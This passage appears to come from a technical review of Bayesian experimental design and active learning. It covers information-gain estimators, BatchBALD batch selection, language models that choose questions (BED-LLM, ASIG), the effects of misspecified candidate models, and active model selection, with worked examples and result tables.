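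The random error shrinks like 1/√N and the bias like 1/M, so *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, recommends an M of order √N. Even then, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) describes a faster method. It starts with an estimate that uses few inner samples, then adds a series of corrections, each for the effect of using more inner samples. The later corrections are small, so they need few simulations.

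Another way to reduce computation is to use each simulated candidate twice, once to produce a response and once as a comparison for the other candidates' responses. Dinkel and colleagues found that also comparing a candidate with its own response makes the averaged prediction too high and the score too low. In their test, this bias was worse for the better queries, which made the best query harder to pick out. Leaving out that comparison restores the upward bias of nested Monte Carlo. That bias also grew with the true score, so it exaggerated the differences between queries and made them easier to rank.

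They tested this on an artificial problem with 100 unknown parameters and ten possible experiments, the best two of which scored 8.49 and 8.08 nats. Their method also simulates the noise 100 times for each run of the model, which takes almost no extra computation. It needed about a hundredth as many model runs as nested Monte Carlo to find the best experiment every time. Another version, which starts with a few runs and drops experiments once they are very likely to be inferior, chose correctly in all 1,000 trials.

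### Contrastive and variational bounds

Comparing a candidate with its own response can be useful when the investigator wants an estimate that is never too high on average. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, call this *prior contrastive estimation*. Candidate m₀ produces the response y, L further candidates serve as contrasts, and the estimate is the average of

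log₂ { p(y | x, m₀) / [(1/(L + 1)) Σ p(y | x, mₗ)] },

where the sum includes m₀ itself.

The next table shows each method's average estimate of the score for query B over many repetitions. The exact score is 0.531 bits.

| Comparison candidates | Nested Monte Carlo | Contrastive estimate | Contrastive ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.268 | 0.266 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.488 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 0.536 | 0.526 | 6.66 |

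The true score lies between the two columns of estimates, so the gap between them is the most that either can be off. With one comparison candidate, nested Monte Carlo compares the candidates in pairs and so gives exactly Box and Hill's upper bound.

The ceiling is log₂(L + 1) bits because the sum in the denominator is at least p(y | x, m₀), which limits the ratio to L + 1. This hardly matters for a yes/no question, but a more informative experiment can exceed the ceiling. The best experiment in Dinkel and colleagues' artificial problem provides 8.49 natural units of information, or 12.2 bits, so a contrastive estimate with fewer than about 4,800 contrasts must be too low. Two very informative queries can both score near the ceiling and look equally good.

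*Variational* methods avoid the inner average by training a neural network to guess the posterior. The network takes a simulated response and returns a distribution q(m | y) over the candidates. Then

I(x) ≥ H(m) + the average of log₂ q(m | y) over simulated pairs.

The shortfall is the average KL divergence of the true posterior from q. Suppose the network gives M1 a probability of 0.8 after a "yes" to B and 0.2 after a "no", when the true posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and splits the rest equally. The bound is then 0.478 bits instead of 0.531. If the aim is to tell a few models apart, q is a classifier that predicts which model produced the simulated data.

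*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) reports that estimators of this kind converge about as fast as ordinary averages. But if the network isn't flexible enough to represent the posterior, the bound stays too low however long the network trains. Foster and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches, drawing the contrasts from q instead of the prior and reweighting them. If q is exact, the resulting estimate is exact and the ceiling no longer applies. Otherwise, the estimate improves with more contrasts.

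A lower bound also lets the query search and the network training run at the same time, because both raise the bound. With an upper bound, training would lower the value while the search raised it. For queries with continuous settings, such as doses or temperatures, Foster and colleagues found that this joint search consistently beat scoring queries one by one, especially when there were many settings to choose. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) builds on the contrastive bound to train policies that plan ahead.

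In *TestBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the largest controlled comparison of such methods. No method was best on every task. Variational posteriors, which earlier comparisons rarely included, were highly competitive when they had modern networks and similar computing time. A well-tuned plan that fixed all the queries in advance also did surprisingly well on several popular tasks. Differences in implementation mattered as much as differences in method, so a small lead in a paper that introduces a new method is weak evidence that the method is better.

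### Posterior samples from a neural network

All these estimates need samples from the posterior, which cannot be computed exactly for a neural network with millions of weights. In 2017 Gal, Islam and Ghahramani applied BALD to image classifiers by approximating the posterior with *dropout*, which takes little computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and was originally used to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. If dropout stays on, each pass through the network uses a different random selection and gives a slightly different prediction. The investigator treats each selection as a candidate drawn from the posterior, so one trained network supplies as many candidates as needed.

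A weakness of using dropout is that the disagreement depends partly on the dropout rate. Walmsley and colleagues switched off half the units in their galaxy classifier, an arbitrary choice made by convention, and note that higher rates make a network more uncertain on average. An ensemble of separately trained networks doesn't need a dropout rate, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. Its disagreement can also come from the training procedure, as Young's results showed.

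Dropout is still used, for example by Morato, Andriotis and Khademi (2025), who chose it for their experiments in *ConBatch-BAL* because it is simple and takes little computation to train. They say *Markov chain* methods, which move through the space of weights and visit plausible settings more often, are more accurate but less efficient.

With any of these methods, samples that are too alike make the scores misleading. Suppose the investigator draws five candidates from the prior of the running example. The chance that M3 is not among them is 0.75⁵, or 24%. If M3 is missing, query C scores zero because M1 and M2 agree on it, so the investigator has no reason to ask the one question that tests M3. Drawing 20 candidates reduces the chance of missing M3 to 0.3%. But if the sampling method can't produce anything like M3, a larger sample doesn't help, and the investigator can't detect the gap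 from the scores.

### Why the best queries make a poor batch

Retraining a large network after every label is slow, and a medical specialist labelling scans won't wait for it. Researchers therefore often choose a *batch* of queries before seeing any answers. The simplest way is to take the queries with the highest individual scores, which maximises the sum of the scores.

The sum counts shared information more than once. Suppose the pool contains two copies of query B, and the second copy always returns the same answer as the first. The second answer is worthless, so the pair provides 0.531 bits, but the individual scores add up to 1.062:

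| Batch | Sum of single scores | Information from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| B and a copy that repeats its answer | 1.062 | 0.531 |
| B twice, with independent noise | 1.062 | 0.742 |
| B and C | 0.943 | 0.852 |

The sum ranks B and C last, although that pair is the most informative.

*BatchBALD* scores the whole batch at once. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, apply the BALD formula to the combined response of b queries:

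I(x₁, …, x_b) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ Σ p(m) × H(yᵢ | xᵢ, m), where the sums run over the queries i and the candidates m.

The noise term is a simple sum because the responses are independent once the model is fixed. The first term isn't, because until the model is known, one response helps to predict another. It requires the probability of every combination of responses:

p(y₁, …, y_b) = Σ p(m) × p(y₁ | x₁, m) × … × p(y_b | x_b, m), summed over the candidates m.

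For B and C, the probability of yes–yes is 0.43, yes–no 0.07, no–yes 0.27 and no–no 0.23. The entropy of this distribution is 1.790 bits, and subtracting 0.469 bits of noise for each query leaves 0.852 bits.

BatchBALD treats the noise in the two identical copies of B as independent, so it would score the pair at 0.742 bits. That is still too high, but low enough to rank the pair below B and C together. The error is small for images that each candidate labels with confidence, because those labels contain little noise.

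### The greedy guarantee

A pool of 1,000 images contains about 10²³ possible batches of ten, so BatchBALD builds the batch greedily. It starts with the best single query, then repeatedly adds the query that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the resulting batch's joint score is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible.

The proof uses the same diminishing-returns argument as the binary search proof. A query adds less to a larger batch because the other responses may already provide some of its information. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least a fraction 1/b of the gap to S, the score of the best batch of b queries. After b steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/b)ᵇ × S, which is less than S/e.

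The guarantee compares one batch with another, so it doesn't cover the loss from fixing all the queries before seeing the first answer, though that loss is small in the running example. The guarantee fails when the investigator only wants to identify the model and when the responses also share a nuisance parameter, as in the exclusive-or example.

The number of label combinations largely determines how much computation is needed. Ten images with ten possible labels each have ten billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues computed the joint entropy exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then estimated it from 10,000 random combinations.

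### BatchBALD on images

The first experiment used handwritten digits, with three slightly different copies of each image in the pool. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores at a time did worse than choosing at random. Adding more copies made this method gradually worse but did not affect BatchBALD.

On the ordinary set of digits, also with batches of ten, the median number of labels over six runs was:

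| Method | Labels for 90% accuracy | Labels for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | 90 | 200 |
| Highest BALD scores | 120 | 250 |
| Highest BALD scores, as reported in 2017 | 145 | 335 |

The last two rows use the same selection rule, so the gap between them comes from the network and its training. At 95% accuracy that gap is larger than the gain from BatchBALD. BatchBALD with batches of ten did almost as well as choosing one image at a time and took much less computing time.

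On a harder dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random choice, but choosing the examples with the highest BALD scores did not. On colour photographs, with a network already trained on other images, BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy, while BALD needed 1,330. Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither method works well when some classes are much more common in the test data, because both are designed to learn about all classes equally.

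The number of posterior samples limits how high a joint score can go. Several of these experiments used ten dropout samples, so no batch could score more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Once a few images have separated the ten samples, the rest of the batch is chosen on very small differences in score. With 100 samples the limit is 6.6 bits, which may partly explain why performance on the digits fell slightly with batches of 40. Kirsch and colleagues suggest noise in the estimates as a possible cause.

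Morato and colleagues list several later methods that need less computation, including k-BALD, which replaces the full joint score with terms for small groups of queries. With groups of two, the score is the sum of the single scores minus the information that each pair of responses shares. This is exact for a batch of two and approximate for larger batches. For B and C, it gives 0.943 − 0.091 = 0.852 bits. Another approach adds randomness to a method that scores queries singly, so that a batch is less likely to consist of near-duplicates.

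Morato and colleagues deal with queries that use different amounts of a limited resource, such as the battery charge a drone needs to photograph each building. One of their two methods builds the batch greedily from the queries that the remaining resource allows. The other divides the remaining amount by the number of places left in the batch and considers only queries that need less than that share, so that one query can't use up everything. When travel distance was limited, both methods needed fewer rounds of labelling than random choice on aerial images of buildings in Rotterdam. The 63% guarantee may no longer hold when queries use different amounts of the resource.

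### Questions in words

For many problems nobody has a list of candidates or a formula for the responses. A doctor asking about symptoms or a shop assistant asking about taste has only a vague set of possibilities in mind. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to supply both parts. For the game of 20 Questions, each turn works as follows:

1. The model lists varied hypotheses about the hidden item. The program discards duplicates and any hypothesis that makes an earlier answer too unlikely, and gives the rest equal probability.
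2. The model proposes several questions, for example ones that would split the hypotheses evenly.
3. For each question and hypothesis, the program reads off the probability that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
4. The program computes the BALD scores from these probabilities and asks the best question.

In Choudhury and colleagues' illustration, the hidden item is a famous man. "Is this person European?" has a predictive entropy of 0.97 bits and an average noise of 0.17, so it scores 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but the answer would be nearly as uncertain even if we knew who the man was, so it scores 0.01. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that the hypothesis determines the answer, which leaves out the noise term and gives the two questions similar scores.

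A language model's probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule. The joint probability of a hypothesis and an answer can depend on which one the model generates first. Choudhury and colleagues rely on the model's probabilities for answers, because a yes/no answer is much simpler than an open-ended hypothesis. They avoid its probabilities for hypotheses, which tend to be concentrated on a few hypotheses.

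They tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with another language model giving the answers. The success rates for GPT-4o, in percent, were:

| How GPT-4o chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly for a good question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Reasoned before asking | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83 | 63 | 40 |
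| Highest predictive entropy | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM without filtering the hypotheses | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The standard errors are up to 5 percentage points, so BED-LLM's lead over predictive entropy is clear for celebrities but not for animals. Without the filter, the same formula did worse on animals and things than using no formula, so the score depends heavily on good samples. Averaged across all the models, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37 percentage points over direct prompting. The six models date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less.

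In a second test, the program asked five multiple-choice questions about a simulated user's taste in films and then recommended ten. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, while choosing questions by predictive entropy brought no improvement. A language model simulated the users and rated the films, so the result may not carry over to real people. It is somewhat reassuring that the advantage was clearest when the users and the questioner were different kinds of model.

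The method is slow because it evaluates every question against every hypothesis at every turn. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, moved this work into training. Their method, ASIG, rewards a language model for asking questions with high BALD scores and for guessing the item in few turns. The trained model then asks each question without this evaluation, which made it 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

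They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 items and tested them on animals and plants, two categories left out of training. ASIG more than doubled the success rate of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and beat BED-LLM on animals. The larger, 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. BED-LLM beat ASIG on plants with the larger model, but did worse than the untrained model on animals. That contradicts Choudhury and colleagues, who never saw BED-LLM lower the success rate, although Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation and different models.

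The training carried over only slightly to MediQ, a test in which the model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of cases in which it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. Hartmann and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of rewarding informative questions from that of rewarding correct guesses, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the BALD score.

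## What happens when no candidate model is true

The earlier calculations mostly assume that one of the candidates generates the real responses. Hoffmann calls this a fairly strong assumption, which people commonly make because it simplifies the mathematics. Statisticians call it *misspecification* when every candidate is wrong. Misspecification also arises when someone treats the best of several AI models as the true one.

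Bayes' rule gives no warning of this, and with enough responses one candidate usually ends up with almost all of the probability. To see which one, let T(y | x) be the true probability of response y to query x, and let w(x) be the share of queries that the investigator spends on x. Because the logarithms of the likelihood ratios add up, each query raises the log odds of M2 against M1 on average by

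Σ w(x) × [D(T‖M1) − D(T‖M2)], summed over the queries x,

where the divergences compare the response probabilities for x. In the long run, the posterior settles on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the queries asked.

When every candidate is wrong, the choice of queries helps determine which one fits the data best in the long run, because a wrong candidate can be close to the truth on some queries and far from it on others. A true candidate has zero divergence from the truth on every query, so no choice of queries can make another candidate fit better in the long run.

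### Two wrong models

Suppose there are two types of input, U and V, and two candidates with equal priors. Neither candidate is right about either type. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of a "yes", and the divergences are in natural units (nats):

| Input type | Truth | M1 | M2 | Divergence of M1 from the truth | Divergence of M2 from the truth | Mutual information at the start |
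|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.091 bits |
| V | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.007 bits |

M1 and M2 disagree much more about U than about V, so U has the higher mutual information whatever the posterior is. An investigator who chooses queries by mutual information therefore never asks about V. M2 is closer to the truth on U, so its log odds over M1 grow by an average of 0.047 nats per query. After 100 queries the average growth is 4.7 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 110 to 1.

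If the investigator divides the queries equally between U and V, M1 eventually wins instead, because its advantage on V is larger than its disadvantage on U. But it gains only 0.007 nats per query on average, so after 100 queries it is ahead only a little more than half the time. Chance typically shifts the log odds by about 5 nats over those 100 queries, so the investigator may well be confident in one of the models without good reason.

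In the long run, the posterior favours M2 if more than 56% of the queries are about U. Which model is better depends on what the investigator wants to predict. M1 has the lower log loss if future inputs are split equally between U and V, and M2 does if nearly all are U. Under squared error, the two models tie with an equal split, since each is wrong by 0.1 on one type and by 0.2 on the other. The investigator should decide deliberately how much weight to give each type, but choosing queries by mutual information sets those weights by default.

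### Adaptive queries with the wrong model

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* reports similar effects in simulations where each setting of a model's parameters counts as a candidate. In the first set, the true curve was quadratic and could be measured anywhere between 0 and 100. Each of 1,000 simulated experiments used 100 queries, chosen either by mutual information or at random. When the investigator fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, mutual information led to good predictions sooner, but both methods ended up equally accurate. When the investigator fitted a straight line, mutual information led to worse predictions than random choice. The harm was greater when the best possible line was further from the true curve.

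In this kind of regression, the best queries don't depend on the responses, so the investigator would choose the same inputs whether or not a straight line described the data well. The harm therefore came from fitting the wrong shape to an unrepresentative set of inputs. A straight line fitted to a few extreme points can be badly wrong in the middle of the range, where a quadratic fitted to the same points could still be right.

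The second set of simulations was about risky choices. Simulated people accepted or refused gambles from a set of 200, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The investigator assumed *expected utility theory*, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its real probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, selecting gambles by mutual information revealed their preferences faster than selecting them at random. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, with parameters that produced choices expected utility theory couldn't reproduce, selecting gambles by mutual information led to systematically worse predictions.

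Both sets of simulations tested predictions on the same range of inputs that the random queries were drawn from. This favours random choice, because its training data resemble the test data. Random queries would not have this advantage for an investigator who cares about unusual inputs.

### Random against theory-driven experiments

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman asked whether scientists should choose experiments at random. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, a 2022 preprint, they simulated groups of scientists who collected data, formed theories and shared their observations or theories with each other. The simulated world consisted of clusters of points in several dimensions. Each theory was a small neural network trained to compress the observations and then reconstruct them. In each experiment, a scientist fixed the value of one dimension and observed the others.

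The scientists followed one of seven strategies. With *confirmation*, they experimented near an earlier observation that their theory explained well. With *falsification*, they chose an observation that it explained badly and experimented near that. With *disagreement*, they experimented near an observation for which their theory and another scientist's made different predictions. With *novelty*, they experimented far from all earlier observations. The other strategies were random choice and two mixtures. Every strategy except random choice began with ten random observations and continued to choose at random 10% of the time.

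Across 9,060 simulations, random choice produced the most accurate theories. The table shows how the average reconstruction error of four other strategies differed from that of random choice, after adjusting for the other settings:

| Strategy | Error on the data collected | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
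| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Compared with the random group, the scientists who used confirmation, disagreement or falsification had theories that fitted their own data better but fitted the world worse. They had collected a narrower set of observations, which was easier to explain, so they could not detect the problem from their own data. Random choice also worked best when the scientists began with good theories, and it worked at least as well as the other strategies when they had only 50 observations.

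The disagreement strategy differs from choosing by mutual information in that it compares the theories of two scientists, doesn't subtract response noise, and looks only near points that someone has already observed. The simulation also tests theories on a representative sample of the world, the kind of sample that random choice collects. In *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), a Santa Fe Institute news release about the journal version of the study, Dubova cautions that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

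In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with more realistic tasks. The true model in each simulation was one of four published models of human cognition, for sorting objects into categories, choosing between lotteries, naming the ink colour of a colour word (the Stroop task) or switching between tasks. The program always fitted a logistic regression, which could reproduce the basic effects of each model but not its exact form. It started with ten evenly spaced experiments, then ran 50 rounds of ten more. The study ran each of five sampling strategies 20 times on each model, for a total of 400 simulations.

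One strategy, *model comparison*, fitted two regressions, one with interactions between the experimental factors and one without, and chose the experiments with the largest squared gap between their predictions. This is Hunter and Reiner's rule. *Least confident* chose the experiments whose predicted response was closest to 50–50, as maximum-entropy sampling does. *Falsification* chose those where a neural network expected the regression to be most wrong. The table shows how much each strategy changed the final squared error over all possible experiments, compared with random choice:

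| Strategy | Categories | Lotteries | Stroop | Task switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model comparison | +39% | +1% | +4% | +37% |
| Falsification | +25% | −2% | +4% | +23% |
| Least confident | −3% | 0% | +3% | −4% |
| Novelty | +6% | 0% | −1% | −1% |

All the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but in the last two rows only the 3% increase on the Stroop task is. Model comparison was worse than random choice on all four tasks, though only slightly on two of them. Falsification was worse than random choice on three tasks and slightly better on one.

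Musslick and colleagues attribute the success of random choice to more varied data. This may contribute, but their results don't show that it is the main cause. They cite a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variance of the responses collected, but a positive correlation means that more varied responses went with larger errors. The correlation probably reflects differences between the tasks, since the lottery task had both the largest errors and the most varied responses. The least-confident strategy also collected much less varied responses than random choice on every task, yet matched its performance on three of them.

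The program in this study could only refit the same regression. A fair test of model-driven experiments should also let the program replace a model that keeps failing, as a scientist can.

### A program that replaces its candidates

Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested a system that builds new candidates after every experiment. Its task was to work out how a simulated agent learns from rewards. The agent repeatedly chose between several options, and an experiment was a table that fixed in advance which options would pay out on each trial. ATLAS started with two random experiments and then repeated four steps:

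1. Train many neural networks from scratch on all the data so far, with different penalties for complexity. The penalties leave each network with few internal variables and connections, so a researcher can read it as a diagram of a possible mechanism.
2. Select a varied set of networks, favouring those that predict held-out data well.
3. Search for the reward table on which the selected networks' predicted behaviour differs most.
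4. Run that experiment on the agent and add the result to the data.

The score in step 3 is the average KL divergence between pairs of networks. Éltető and colleagues present it as an approximation to the expected information gain, and it is proportional to Box and Hill's upper bound for equally weighted models. To maximise the score, the program starts from each of 128 random tables, changes one entry at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score.

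They tested ATLAS on a *Q-learning* agent, which learns a value for each option, and an *actor-critic* agent, which learns its preferences separately from its estimate of how much reward to expect. After 100 experiments, all eight runs for each agent had recovered the correct diagram of the agent's internal variables and their connections. With randomly chosen experiments, it took 1,000 to do as well. With experiments modelled on those researchers normally use, in which the chance of reward drifts over time, it also took 1,000 for the Q-learning agent, and the results for the actor-critic agent were never as good. Across all the measures, ATLAS needed between a tenth and a fifth as many experiments as random choice.

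The two earlier studies, which these results seem to contradict, used different conditions. Earlier work had used both agents as test cases for this type of network. The true mechanism was therefore not among the candidate models at the start, but training could produce it, whereas no amount of data could turn Musslick and colleagues' logistic regression into the true model. The prediction tests also used experiments that the researchers had designed to reveal important patterns of behaviour, so choosing experiments at random no longer had the advantage of producing training data that resembled the test data.

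ATLAS has not yet been tested on real people or animals, who may learn in ways its networks cannot represent. Each round also requires training a new set of networks, which is the slowest step. The training time is worthwhile if an experiment takes weeks in a laboratory, but less so if it takes a few seconds online.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose some queries at random, but a small share would not change the winner in the U and V example. If the random queries are split equally between U and V and the rest go to U, at least 87% of all queries must be random before M1 wins, which loses most of the benefit of choosing queries. Dubova and colleagues' theory-driven scientists also chose at random 10% of the time, and this did not solve the problem. A small random share is more useful if the investigator gives extra weight to responses from under-represented inputs,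 as LURE does when it corrects average errors. With 10% random queries, M1 would then win in the long run, although the weighted result would no longer be an ordinary posterior.

Another option is to build the future inputs into the score. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, multiply the mutual information by a factor that rewards queries for making the training inputs more like the test inputs. They also show that resemblance is not the only thing that matters. Let f* be the true value at some input, f̄ the prediction of the best available candidate and f̂ the prediction of the fitted model. The squared error is then

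(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × (f̄ − f*) × (f̂ − f̄).

The first term is the error that no amount of data can remove, and the second comes from having too little data or the wrong data. The third depends on whether these two errors have the same direction. Suppose the truth is 10 and the best candidate predicts 12. A fitted model that differs from the best candidate by 1 could predict 11, with a squared error of 1, or 13, with a squared error of 9.

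Tang and colleagues' full method adds another factor, which favours inputs where the fitted model differs from a second model that stands in for the best candidate. With misspecified models, it had the lowest prediction error in all three test problems, which were fitting a curve, locating hidden signal sources and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug. In the last two, its queries resembled the test inputs less than any other method's did, so resemblance alone can't explain its success. The investigator must know what the test inputs will be like and set several constants, which Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose. They also found that adjusting one property of the queries affects the others.

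Checking the fit takes little work. After 100 queries about U, the investigator should have seen about 80 "yes" responses. M2 predicts 90, give or take 3, and M1 predicts 60, give or take 5. Both are clearly wrong, even though the posterior strongly favours M2. But the check covers only the queries the investigator has asked. If M2 were exactly right about U and wrong about V, it would pass every check until someone asked about V. Some of the random queries are therefore best kept for checking the fit.

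The investigator can also make the check part of the posterior by adding an "other" model, M0. Suppose M0 allows the probability of a "yes" to be anything from 0 to 1, separately for U and V, and all three models start with equal probabilities. After 80 "yes" responses to 100 queries about U, M0 has a probability of 0.89 and M2 has 0.11. M0 needs this much data to overtake M2 because its probability is spread over many possible rates. After 16 "yes" responses to 20 queries, M2 would still be almost twice as probable as M0.

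Even with M0 added, U remains the better query after those 100 responses if the score measures only information about which model is true. If it also counts information about M0's unknown rates, as Borth's criterion does, the score is 0.25 bits for a query about V and only 0.01 for another about U. However, M0 explains nothing, so if it becomes the most probable model, the investigator knows that the others are wrong but still has to find a better one. With many types of input, the investigator also has to learn many rates for M0.

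A less drastic change is to keep the candidates but make their predictions less definite. In the regression simulations described earlier, *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* reports that assuming ten times the true standard deviation of the noise removed the disadvantage of adaptive queries. This happened even with the queries chosen under the original noise level, so the improvement came from less confident predictions and not from better queries. However, the investigator can then conclude less from the same amount of data.

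More flexible error terms let the size and direction of a model's error vary between inputs. Abdulsamad and colleagues cite work that adds a Gaussian process to the model for this purpose. A flexible term can learn where the model is wrong, but it makes the model's own parameters harder to interpret. It can also defeat the purpose of comparing models, because if M1 and M2 could both freely correct their predictions for U and V, both would fit the data and the investigator could hardly tell them apart.

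Abdulsamad and colleagues' own method is a *maximin* objective, which chooses the query that does best in the worst case. They imagine an opponent who changes the probabilities of models and responses to make the query as uninformative as possible. The opponent can move only a limited KL divergence away from the investigator's assumptions. The resulting score is

I_α(x) = α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ [Σ p(m) × p(y | x, m)^α]^(1/α),

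where the outer sum runs over responses and the inner sum over candidates. The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives the opponent more freedom. As α approaches 1, the score becomes ordinary mutual information, and as it approaches 0, every query becomes worthless. Bayes' rule changes as well:

new probability of m ∝ p(m) × p(y | x, m)^α.

With α = 0.5, each response therefore counts for half as much as usual.

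Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. In the first, the investigator fitted a straight line and assumed normally distributed errors, but the real errors included more extreme values. With the best queries for each setting, the typical error in the parameters was slightly lower for α = 0.056 (0.247) than for α = 1 (0.257). In the second, the investigator divided 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate the success rate of each, and the real results varied more than the model allowed. The error fell from 0.106 for α = 1 to 0.071 for α = 0.147, but the lower setting assigned all 100 people to one version, leaving no data on the other for a comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the method can be too cautious. They have no rule for adjusting α as data arrive, and the method plans only one query at a time.

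The maximin objective does not solve the U and V problem either. With α = 0.5, U scores 0.048 bits and V scores 0.004 bits, and U keeps the higher score whatever the posterior is. The investigator still asks only about U and ends up favouring M2, though the odds after 100 queries are typically about 10 to 1 instead of 110 to 1.

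## Finding the best AI model with few labelled examples

A biologist with 1,000 unlabelled wildlife photographs needs a model to classify them and has many to choose from. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1.9 million trained models on a single website. A model that did well on other people's photographs may do badly on these, so the biologist has to label some of them to test the models. *Active model selection* means choosing which examples to label in order to find the best of several trained models. The candidates are the trained models, a query is an unlabelled example, and the response is its correct label.

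The "true model" here is the classifier that would score highest if someone labelled the whole pool, and a candidate's posterior probability is a belief about whether it would be that classifier. None of the candidates is assumed to have produced the labels, so all of them are wrong in the sense of the previous section, but this does limited harm because the pool is finite. Once the investigator has labelled every example on which the candidates disagree, the ranking is exact. Badly chosen queries can waste labels or leave the wrong model ranked first when the budget runs out, but labelling the remaining disagreements would correct the ranking.

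Suppose two models give yes/no answers and differ on 100 of 1,000 examples. The first is right on 60 of these and the second on 40, so their overall accuracies might be 90% and 88%. The other 900 examples don't affect which model is better. An investigator who labels examples at random uses about nine in ten labels on those 900, and needs about 400 labels for a 95% chance of picking the better model, compared with about 40 when labelling only examples where the models differ.

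Those 40 labels say little about how good the winner is, because on them it scores about 60% instead of 90%.

### Estimating a single model's score

*Active testing* is the related task of estimating one model's score from few labels. An example that all the models get wrong in the same way doesn't help to choose between them, but it matters in active testing because it lowers the score. The usual approach is to sample examples that the model probably gets wrong and correct the resulting bias with weights such as LURE's.

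An investigator could run active testing on every candidate and choose the one with the best estimate. Kay and colleagues tried a version of this on 26 tasks, and it was the best method on only one of them. Weighted estimates vary a lot when there are few labels, which is when the investigator most needs to compare models.

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, apply information gain to this task. They start from a benchmark that other models have already completed, and the cost they want to reduce is that of running a new model on every item. Their method groups the items on which the earlier models had identical scores and gives the new model an unknown ability on each group. If the earlier models did about equally well on two groups, the prior assumes that the new one will too. With normal distributions, the information that an item gives about the overall score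 is

½ × log(variance of the overall score before / variance after).

BayesAME picks the item with the highest value, and picks at random when many items have the same scores from earlier models. It stops when the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a width the user sets. In Cordero Encinar and colleagues' experiments, it beat random selection, which some researchers had doubted was possible. But it needs complete scores for earlier models, which don't exist for newly collected photographs.

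### Model Selector: one error rate for every model

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, reduce the problem to one number. Their method, Model Selector, assumes that the best model mislabels each example with probability ε, independently of the others. When a label arrives, Bayes' rule becomes

new probability of m ∝ p(m) × (1 − ε) if m predicted the label, or p(m) × ε if it didn't.

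Each label therefore raises the odds favouring a model that was right over one that was wrong by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε. The method queries the example with the highest mutual information. It needs only the models' predicted labels, not their confidence or access to their internals.

With equal priors, a model's posterior depends only on how many labels it has predicted correctly, so for any ε below 0.5, the most probable model is the one with the most correct predictions. The choice of ε affects only which examples the method selects next.

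The best model's overall error rate is a poor guide to ε because it includes all the easy examples, which there is no reason to select. If that rate is 10%, the factor is 9, and Okanovic and colleagues found that factors of this size make the method overreact. In the two-model example, the better model is right 90% of the time overall but on only 60% of the disagreements, so a label on a disagreement should change the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The first two labels both favour the worse model about 16% of the time. When that happens, a factor of 9 gives the worse model odds of 81 to 1, while a factor of 1.5 gives it odds of only 2.25 to 1.

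A factor of 1.5 corresponds to ε = 0.4. It also equals 9, the factor for ε = 0.1, raised to the power of 0.185, so using it is the same as keeping ε at 0.1 and giving each label less than a fifth of its normal weight. Abdulsamad and colleagues' maximin method discounts responses in the same way to protect against wrong models.

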